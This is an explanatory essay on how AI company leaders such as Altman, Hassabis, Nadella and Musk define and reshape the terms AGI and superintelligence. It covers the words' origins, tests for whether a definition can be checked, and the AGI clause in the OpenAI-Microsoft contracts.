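# How AI executives use and change the words AGI, superintelligence and safety

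## Which words are in dispute, and who uses them?

People agree only that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at about human level or above. In the research literature, superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. The leaders of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, use these words for what they are trying to build. When they talk about the dangers, they use "safety" and "alignment" (making a system do what someone intends). The meaning of each word changes with the speaker, the year and the audience.

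Fortune (2026) called AGI "stubbornly amorphous" at a time when companies together worth more than $1 trillion named it as their goal. The magazine reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody has defined it or found a way to measure it, and that others suspect companies like it for the same reason, since it is easy to claim great progress towards an undefined goal. Both complaints concern how companies use the word now. The word is older than OpenAI and DeepMind, and the people who first spread it used it for a different purpose.

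### Where the words came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland on how new technologies might set off an arms race. He meant AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in almost any kind of industrial or military work, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. It need not be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud also saw little distance between equalling people and surpassing them, because a machine that reasons as well as a person never tires, reads databases directly and does not need twenty years of schooling before it can be copied.

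The phrase turned up a second time around 2002, apparently independently. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. Their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for John Searle's thesis about whether machines have minds. So Ben Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it. He thought "general" was a problem because no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody had a clear idea what "intelligence" meant. Only some years later did someone point him to Gubrud's paper. (In 2025 Science News'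 *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dated the coinage to the mid-20th century. That fits the ambition, but Goertzel knew of no use of the phrase before 1997.)

Researchers used the new name to signal a common cause. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, announced that they were naming a field, and they distinguished it from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who helped to organise the field, recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he has kept up since 2007, that about 40 researchers came to a first workshop in 2006. They had no agreed definition, but they shared the view that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, and they felt that the name "AI" had come to mean problem-specific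 work.

People outside the group understood the term AGI differently. Two of them spoke to Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* in 2024. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute saw the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of single-task systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI at the time, called it "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the narrow work later contributed to machine intelligence.

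For years, saying "AGI" was somewhat embarrassing. An article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers website describes Demis Hassabis on a San Francisco stage in August 2010, starting to say what he wanted to build and stalling before he said "AGI".

"Superintelligence" began with a firmer definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. He left open what such an intellect runs on and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. By the same reasoning, a system that beats every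 mathematician and programmer but lacks general wisdom or social skill would not qualify. Bostrom's later wording, in an essay on the website Edge, is if anything stricter, requiring a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in every significant cognitive domain.

The early AGI researchers distinguished generality from superhuman ability, though they expected one to lead to the other. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in September 2026. Musser finds that the two ideas have since merged in ordinary use.

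### The speakers and their listeners

Nine executives have done much to spread these words. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and prefers the term "powerful AI". Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and controls it through special voting shares. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI and now heads xAI, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, and joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia. He returned to the company on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after resigning (*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, The Korea Times, 2026).

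Huang's position differs from that of the others because he gains if the industry as a whole believes in its goal, whoever reaches it. NDTV Profit's *'Mistake Corrected'* (2026) notes that Musk's and Altman's companies both run on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has also put billions of dollars into AI startups that buy its chips.

Several of the nine have made large promises about AI and also warned of its dangers. leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, a repost of a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, collects some of the promises: Amodei's "country of geniuses", Hassabis's "era of maximum human flourishing", and Altman's abundance and prosperity. In 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

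They speak to at least six audiences, and the occasions give a fair idea of what each wants to hear:

- Staff want to know that the work matters and that the person in charge is up to it. Huang told a packed atrium of cheering employees that he would be a better chief executive the second time.
- Investors want growth that lasts. When people on Wall Street warned that Nvidia was propping up its own sales, Huang answered that it was financing genuine demand.
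- Customers want a product that is worth buying now. On 1 December 2026 Altman appeared at a conference of Amazon Web Services, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports his prediction that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.
- Legislators want to know what a law would cover and who is in control. Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI.
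- Courts need a meaning that a judge can apply to the facts, because one side has to win.
- The public wants to hear what will happen to its jobs and whether the technology is safe.

The audiences overlap. The day before the Amazon event, Altman wrote on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Investors, regulators and rival companies could all read it.

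### Vague, ambiguous and shifting words

People often call AGI "vague" when they mean one of three separate faults.

The word "general" is vague, with clear cases at both ends and no sharp boundary between them. A chess program is narrow and a person who can cook, argue and do accounts is general, but it is unclear how many tasks a machine must master to count as general. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels that their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called "very practical". Scientific American pointed out that even their paper did not set the number of tasks that separates a narrow system from a general one. Someone has to choose that number, because studying the machine more closely will not reveal it.

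An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, and each may be quite clear. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, while others are really asking whether a machine is conscious. He uses it for breadth alone. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so for him AGI arrived with them. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, says that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. These two could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Nor does ambiguity require fuzziness: Wang lists several readings of "general" in the research literature, and one of them, the ability to solve every computable problem, is fully mathematical. (The best-known model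 built on it, AIXI, is itself impossible to compute.)

What counts as AGI has changed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The later "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and people dropped the physical part of the goal. Mitchell describes a drift to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to most of the "economically valuable" tasks a person could do that way. These changes didn't require bad faith, but someone who announces AGI in 2026 may be right by the recent standard and plainly wrong by the coffee test.

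A speaker can clarify a vague word by setting a threshold, an ambiguous word by choosing one meaning, and a word whose meaning changes over time by dating the definition, and AGI needs all three.

### Four questions to ask of a sentence

A statement has operational content when a listener can get four answers out of it:

- **What is measured?** It might be a test score, a share of jobs or a sum of money.
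- **What level counts?** A measure without a level gives a direction of travel and no finishing line.
- **Who decides?** The speaker, a board, an outside evaluator and a judge may all read the same evidence differently.
- **What follows?** Reaching the level might stop a training run, trigger a payment, or change nothing.

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by Frederic Lardinois in The New Stack on the press briefing for Astra. According to the report, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on it) and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His remarks give almost no answer to the four questions of what is measured,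 what level counts, who judges and what follows, so a critic could hardly prove him wrong. The coffee test is much clearer because it has a task and a pass mark, and any bystander can judge the result, although nothing follows from passing except the label.

OpenAI's later proposal falls in between. On 30 November 2026, the day of Altman's post on X, he and Brockman published an essay that called for limits on superintelligence relative to people. They argued that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) both report that they favour perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of "model IQ", as the basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations.

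Perplexity has a standard formula. A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the piece that came $i$-th, then its perplexity over $N$ pieces is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten scores 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. The score depends on the text, so a threshold means little without a specified text.

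That answers the first question fairly well. On the second, neither news report gives a figure for any threshold. On the third, Altman wrote that "society" will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he didn't specify who would make that decision. The fourth is partly answered. Developers must show safeguards, and the criteria for passing the first threshold should centre on whether people can still monitor the models.

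A developer could fill the gaps with one more sentence, for example by promising to stop training when a model's perplexity on a sealed test text falls below 5, as measured by a named outside laboratory, until that laboratory confirms that people can still monitor the model. The 5 is arbitrary, but this rule answers all four questions, and an outsider could catch a company breaking it. It might still be a bad rule, since the four questions only establish whether a rule can be checked. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, can make it far better at hard tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a dangerous model could have a perplexity well above 5.

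Many honest statements would fail these questions, and that is acceptable. Goertzel and Pennachin were naming an ambition for a few dozen colleagues, and nobody's rights or safety depended on exactly what counted as AGI. The questions start to matter when a speaker claims that a milestone has been reached, or promises what the company will do when it is.

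## How do AI company leaders define AGI?

In its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Journalists were still quoting this definition in 2026. It is more concrete than anything Goertzel's circle had agreed on, because it concerns what a machine gets done rather than how it thinks. But an outsider would still have to settle many questions to apply it.

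### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes the phrase to mean that a system can do the work without a person directing every action, and applies that reading to OpenAI's newest model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent, up from 65.7 per cent for its predecessor. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a workflow of several steps, it scored 41.4 per cent. These are reasonable measures of autonomy, but OpenAI never wrote down what score would count as "highly" autonomous. Nor did it distinguish autonomy in carrying out a task from autonomy in choosing goals. In January 2025, TIME illustrated the definition with a system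 that could manage a complex coding project from start to finish, but a person could still choose the project.

The definition uses the plural "systems", but TIME quoted it as "a highly autonomous system". The difference matters because a company could have one program that reads X-rays better than radiologists, another that drives better than lorry drivers, and several hundred more of the same kind. Together they might outperform people at most work, although none of them would be general. The definition doesn't exclude this case, although the word "general" in AGI presumably does.

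"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. At Astra's launch, OpenAI advertised a job search that took the model 2 minutes 51 seconds and would take a person five hours, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. That is about a hundred times as fast, but it doesn't show whether the model found better jobs. A system that does slightly worse work for almost no money could also take over an occupation without outperforming anybody in it.

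"Humans" might mean the average adult, the average person who does the job for a living, or the best person in the world at it. These are very different standards for tax law or surgery.

"Most" requires a way of counting. Suppose that job $j$ takes up $h_j$ hours of people's time at an hourly wage of $w_j$, and let $a_j$ be 1 if the machine outperforms people at the job and 0 if it does not. Someone who counts hours gets the share

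$$S_{\text{hours}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j h_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

and someone who counts pay gets

$$S_{\text{pay}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j h_j}{\sum_j w_j h_j}.$$

Suppose a town has 100 workers who all work the same hours, 60 in physical jobs at \$20 an hour and 40 in desk jobs at \$50 an hour. A machine that beats people at every desk job, and at nothing else, covers 40 per cent of the hours but 62.5 per cent of the pay. If AGI means beating people at more than half of all work, this machine is AGI when work is measured by pay but not when it is measured by hours.

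"Economically valuable" makes this worse, because value depends on prices and AI changes prices. If competition from the machine pushes desk wages in the town down to \$20, the machine's share of the pay falls from 62.5 to 40 per cent, and the town no longer has AGI even though the machine works as well as before. An assessor could avoid this by fixing the wages of some base year, but someone has to choose the year. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, is also valuable, and the Charter does not indicate whether it counts.

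Finally, the word "work" in the phrase does not exclude physical labour, and much paid work is physical. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Read literally, OpenAI's goal therefore depended on machines that he did not expect for another two years.

OpenAI also didn't say who would decide when AGI had been reached. Unlike most later definitions, though, its definition came with a consequence. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying that trigger requires estimating the odds of reaching a point that nobody has precisely defined. The company's agreements with Microsoft later needed firmer wording, including a reported test of \$100 billion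 in profits.

The day after the Charter came out, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted its definition of AGI, then paraphrased it by saying that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people". OpenAI made a similar change in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI in the same mission sentence as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Being smarter than people is different from doing most of their jobs better. A system could be smarter than any accountant and still be useless at keeping a client's books for a year.

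### Altman's versions, 2023 to 2026

When Altman spoke for himself, he usually set a different standard. By January 2023 he had several times described AGI as a fairly intelligent and competent co-worker, according to *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* (Miessler, 2023). His best-known wording appeared that September in a New York magazine profile, which described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) both credited the quote to The New Yorker instead.

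This was a lower bar than the Charter's, since the machine had only to match an ordinary person rather than outperform "humans". It was also clearer, although the meaning of "median" depends on the group being measured. For example, the median person a law firm could hire can practise law, but the median adult cannot. IBTimes UK reported that critics took the definition as a plan to replace people of middling skill.

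Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave another definition when she appeared with Altman at a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023. OODA Loop (2023) reported that she described AGI as a system that would generalise across many domains and be "equivalent to human work". Altman argued that people ten years earlier would have taken ChatGPT for AGI. "I think it's great that the goalposts keep getting moved," he said, though he expected that people would have to agree on a definition within a decade, if not sooner. The Decoder connected his argument with an old quip by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever machines cannot do yet.

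In July 2024 OpenAI tried a scale instead of a definition. Fortune (2024) described its five levels, which the company had shown to staff at an all-hands meeting:

1. chatbots that hold a conversation
2. human-level problem solving
3. agents, which can take actions
4. AI that can aid invention
5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation

Windows Central reported that by December, OpenAI had placed itself on the second level with o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Altman told Bloomberg, referring to the levels, that some people "would call each of those AGI", and that he hoped the levels would give "some more specific grounding" than a yes or no. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* includes both remarks.

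The levels help a little, because "we are at level 2" is a narrower claim than "we are close to AGI". But they describe kinds of activity without specifying how well a system must perform them, so a company can say it has reached a level as soon as it has one example of the activity. AI systems also don't have to reach the levels in order. A program can contribute to a mathematical discovery (level 4) while still needing a person to supervise it when it books a flight (level 3).

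In the same Bloomberg interview, published on 5 January 2025, Altman said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". That evening he wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that he was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The two statements are a bit awkward together but don't contradict each other, since he could think that other people had made the word sloppy while OpenAI kept a settled meaning. But OpenAI had used at least two meanings. If "traditionally" meant the Charter's definition, as TIME assumed, he was claiming that OpenAI knew how to build machines that beat people at most paid work. He was claiming much less if he meant the median co-worker.

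Five weeks later, in *Three Observations*, dated 9 February 2025, Altman (2025) gave his most careful definition. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said OpenAI generally meant "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This version no longer mentions autonomy, economic value or outperforming humans, and "many fields" asks for less than "most" work. Strictly speaking, "increasingly complex" describes a trend rather than a threshold. In a footnote, Altman explained that he was trying to communicate clearly and did not mean to alter the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He thus openly acknowledged that the word's meaning for his readers differed from its meaning in the contract. He thought the footnote silly and said he had added it to head off journalists looking for clicks.

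After that, Altman mostly talked about the word itself. At a 2025 conference held by the data company Snowflake, he said that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", because people define it differently and "the same person often will define it differently" (AI Magazine, 2025). Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports that he admitted in another interview to having several definitions himself. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, CNBC asked him whether the model brought AGI closer, and he replied that AGI is "not a super useful term", according to Newsio (2025), which reposted the story. He mentioned one possible definition, an AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world", but objected that the nature of work keeps changing. This is the same difficulty as with prices in the town, and it is a fair objection to his own company's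 Charter.

Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasted this with Altman's confidence in January. But Altman still had some standard for AGI in mind that summer, because he also said that GPT-5 fell short. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* explained that the model lacked the ability to keep learning after its release. None of his earlier definitions had mentioned that requirement, although a good co-worker would be expected to learn on the job.

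On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeated OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone but did not define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the new text with the Charter and noted a shift in focus from the future to the present. In August Altman spoke to TIME for Heath's (2026) profile, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) relays the profile's main claims that OpenAI would have a system Altman considered AGI before the end of the year, and that Mark Chen, who leads its research, put the company about 80 per cent of the way there. Infobae pointed out that no scale exists for measuring that percentage. More usefully, Altman said that the ability to invent new things came especially close to what he meant by AGI. Within about a week he told the Sources podcast that "at best it's a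 very poorly defined term", and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term".

Most of these remarks make the same complaint about the word, calling it "sloppy", "weakly defined", "not super useful" or "poorly defined". Altman offers fewer definitions, and they don't move in one direction. In 2023 his standard was an average employee. In February 2025 it was human-level problem solving across many fields. By August 2026 he was stressing invention, which the average employee rarely manages. The 2023 definition set a lower bar than OpenAI's Charter, which fits the suspicion that the company keeps lowering the bar so that it can claim to have reached AGI, but that suspicion doesn't explain why Altman then raised it.

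### Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Musk and LeCun

Hassabis has been the most consistent. For years he has defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, reasoning that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He has also suggested testing whether a system trained on what physicists knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an April 2026 interview, covered in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said today's systems lack several of the abilities he requires: learning continually from experience, remembering reliably, reasoning without elementary mistakes, and performing consistently.

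In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could come in 2028 or 2029. Because his definition did not change, readers can take the new forecast as a change of mind about the technology. To compare two of Altman's forecasts, they first have to check which definition of AGI he was using in each.

Zuckerberg declined to define AGI. When he announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue general intelligence, he told The Verge that he did not have a "one-sentence, pithy definition". He said that breadth mattered most to him, and that one could quibble over whether the term meant human level or something beyond it. By July 2025 he was using a different term, as Amodei does with "powerful AI". He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", as the Guardian article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025)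 noted.

Nadella proposed using economic growth as the test for AGI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he dismissed companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 per cent. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double, while one growing at 10 per cent takes a little over seven, so nobody would miss the change. The test has the advantage of specifying a measure and a threshold, with the statisticians who compile national accounts as judges. It also suited Microsoft, which at the time stood to lose rights if OpenAI reached AGI. That interest does not make the test a bad one, but it is a reason to notice how high the threshold is.

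Musk set the highest human standard. In April 2024, he told the Norwegian fund manager Nicolai Tangen that AGI would probably come within two years "if you define AGI as smarter than the smartest human." He offered this as one possible definition, which measures intelligence rather than work and compares the machine with one person at a time.

Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start a company, thinks the term AGI is a mistake. He says human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. He prefers to talk about human-level AI, which he judges largely by performance in the physical world. He points to driving, which a teenager learns with about twenty hours of practice, while no machine learns anything that quickly. When LeCun dismissed general intelligence in a December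 2025 interview, Hassabis answered on X that he was plainly wrong and had confused "general" with "universal". Hassabis argued that the brain has limits in practice but could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory. Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun replied that they mostly disagreed about vocabulary, since he objected only to using "general" to mean "human-level".

The table sets the main versions side by side. "Open" means that the speaker did not address the point.

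| Version | What it measures | Human standard | Autonomy | Physical work | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | "Highly autonomous" | Included on a literal reading | Open |
| Altman (2023) | Fitness for a job | Median person one could hire | That of an employee | Open | An employer, by implication |
| Altman (February 2025) | Complex problems in many fields | "Human level" | Open | Open | Open |
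| Altman (August 2026) | Invention of new things, above all | Open | Open | Open | Altman himself |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | The full range, up to Einstein | Open, but it must learn continually | Outside the definition | Open; he suggests a test |
| Zuckerberg (2024) | Breadth of abilities | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Nadella (2025) | Growth of the world economy | None | Irrelevant | Counts through output | Statisticians |
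| Musk (2024) | Intelligence | The smartest person | Open | Open | Open |
| LeCun (2025) | Human-level intelligence; he rejects "general" | People, as specialists | Open | Central to his examples | Open |

### Which differences matter

LeCun and Hassabis's quarrel over "general" is mostly about the word, not about which machines would qualify. A machine with every human cognitive ability would meet Hassabis's definition of AGI and would also be what LeCun calls human-level AI. They do disagree about how to build such a machine and how close anyone is to doing so, but neither question depends on the definition.

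The gap between Murati's "equivalent to" and the Charter's "outperform" is real on paper and probably small in practice. A program that equals a competent worker also works through the night, and the company can run ten thousand copies of it, so it would soon outperform people on speed and cost. (It would not outperform them on quality, which is the reading that someone choosing a surgeon would care about.)

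Two imaginary machines show the larger differences between these definitions. The first can do any computer-based job about as well as the typical employee, work for weeks without help, and learn new procedures as it goes, but it has never had an original idea and has no body. It is clearly AGI by Altman's 2023 standard. Whether it meets the Charter's definition depends on whether one counts hours or pay, as in the town with 100 workers, and on whether speed is enough to "outperform" humans. Zuckerberg would probably accept it for its breadth. It fails Hassabis's test because it will never produce general relativity. It also fails Musk's test and lacks the quality that Altman emphasised in August 2026.

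The other machine does only mathematics. It proves theorems that people have failed to prove for a century, and it invents new methods along the way, but someone has to set up each problem, and it forgets everything once the problem is solved. It comes close to what Altman described to TIME. It doesn't meet the 2023 definition, because no one would hire it as a co-worker. It also does very little of the world's economically valuable work. Hassabis would reject it because it is narrow and doesn't remember past problems.

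This second case is more plausible than it sounds, because AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in most office work. A leader whose definition of AGI stresses invention will therefore tend to consider it reached sooner than one whose definition stresses reliability.

Nadella's test differs from the others because it can give opposite answers for the same machine at different times. Growth could stay near its usual rate for ten years after the AI office worker arrived, while firms reorganised, regulators hesitated and customers insisted on talking to a person. The test can also fail in the other direction, because a boom in factories built by robots, each with a narrow skill, might push growth to 10 per cent even if no single system was general.

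## What hung on the word AGI in OpenAI's contracts and in court?

When Nadella proposed economic growth as the test for AGI in February 2025, his company, Microsoft, was due to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The contract clause that set this condition dated from 2019. The two companies revised it in 2023 and 2025, each time changing who could cut Microsoft off and how much it would lose, and dropped it in April 2026.

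### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become an ordinary product company. It decided to license what it called its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no conflict with OpenAI's founding ideals, because the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

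Seen this way, the clause was a safeguard. OpenAI's founders had argued early on about who would control AGI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a September 2017 email in which Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Anyone who shares that worry has a good reason to keep AGI from an investor.

The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so a collection of narrow programs could not have met it. The contract's definition has the Charter's other problems.

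Before October 2025, OpenAI alone decided whether the definition of AGI had been met, according to Fortune (2025), and within OpenAI the decision fell to the nonprofit's board. The definition was too loose for anyone to check that decision. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its best technology to itself or sell it elsewhere. Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration, and Fortune reported that it feared an early one.

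OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft probably did more than the definition of AGI to keep it from declaring AGI. Nadella, testifying in Musk's case, described two further investments, in 2021 and 2023, which brought the total to $13 billion. If OpenAI had declared AGI to get rid of its main backer, it would have struggled to find another.

Microsoft may have accepted these terms because it did not expect AGI soon, and giving up the rights to something that may never exist is a small concession. GeekWire quotes an internal email from the early years of the relationship in which Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026) reports that Nadella described the early relationship as a loss leader, in which Microsoft offered discounted services and hoped for a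 marketing benefit.

### 2023: the $100 billion test

By 2023 Microsoft was investing $10 billion at once, and the rights it might lose were worth much more. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage, which says that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, those profits came to about $100 billion.

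The test thus concerned the capacity to earn the money, so OpenAI could meet it before earning the full amount. The $100 billion was a cumulative total. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that it was an annual figure, but admitted that its writer could not read the original report. The financial test did not entirely replace the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the test as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

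Reports differ on who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. WIRED reported in mid-2025 that the contract contained two routes. OpenAI's board could declare AGI in the Charter's sense by itself, but a claim of "sufficient AGI", the profit-based version, needed Microsoft's agreement. If that is right, the board could still declare AGI without the profits. If The Information's "only when" is right, it no longer could. The 2019 contract can't settle this because it predates the profit test.

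The reports also conflict about what Microsoft stood to lose. The Decoder reported that a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether it was AGI or not. Evidence from the companies suggests otherwise. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of the testimony, Microsoft first gained rights to post-AGI technology in 2025, and OpenAI's announcement that year presented those rights as new.

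Thurrott argued that the test was "decidedly in Microsoft's favor", since a company that had never made a profit would take a very long time to reach $100 billion. His argument holds if OpenAI had to earn the money, but it is weaker if OpenAI only had to show that it could.

### When could OpenAI have passed?

According to press reports on the test, OpenAI was on course for about $4 billion in revenue in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* put its losses until then at $44 billion. These are old figures for a fast-growing company, but *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* described it in May 2026 as nowhere near turning a profit.

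Suppose profits did begin in 2029. In a fast case, OpenAI earns $10 billion that year and doubles its profit every year afterwards. In a slow case, it earns a steady $20 billion a year. In either case, someone has to decide whether the $44 billion of earlier losses counts against the total.

The target may also have risen. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports evidence that Microsoft had a target return of $92 billion, which would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. Most of the investors' $100 billion maximum may therefore have been Microsoft's, although no published document connects the two figures. If the AGI test followed the rising figure, its target would be about $191 billion by 2029.

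| Profits OpenAI must have earned | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, ignoring earlier losses | 2032 | End of 2033 |
| $100 billion, after making up $44 billion of losses | End of 2032 | Early 2036 |
| $92 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year | 2034 | Never |

The last answer is "never" because the target would grow by about $38 billion in 2030 alone, while OpenAI would earn $20 billion that year. In the fast case OpenAI catches up, but only by making $320 billion in 2034, which is a lot to assume.

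The reported wording, "ability to generate", could give a much earlier date. Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI had forecast that a new model would make $25 billion a year for four years. It could have claimed AGI that year, before making any profit. Microsoft could have replied that $10 billion a year was more realistic, or $40 billion over four years. OpenAI could then have counted ten years instead of four and reached $100 billion again. Because the reported wording does not limit the period, any steadily profitable product would eventually reach the threshold.

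If OpenAI's board had been able to act alone, it could have declared AGI without a forecast when the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine years before the earliest date in the table. It could have cited the same praise from Microsoft's researchers that Musk later used in court.

### October 2025: a panel of experts

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated for almost a year while OpenAI was trying to restructure its for-profit business. Under their agreement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

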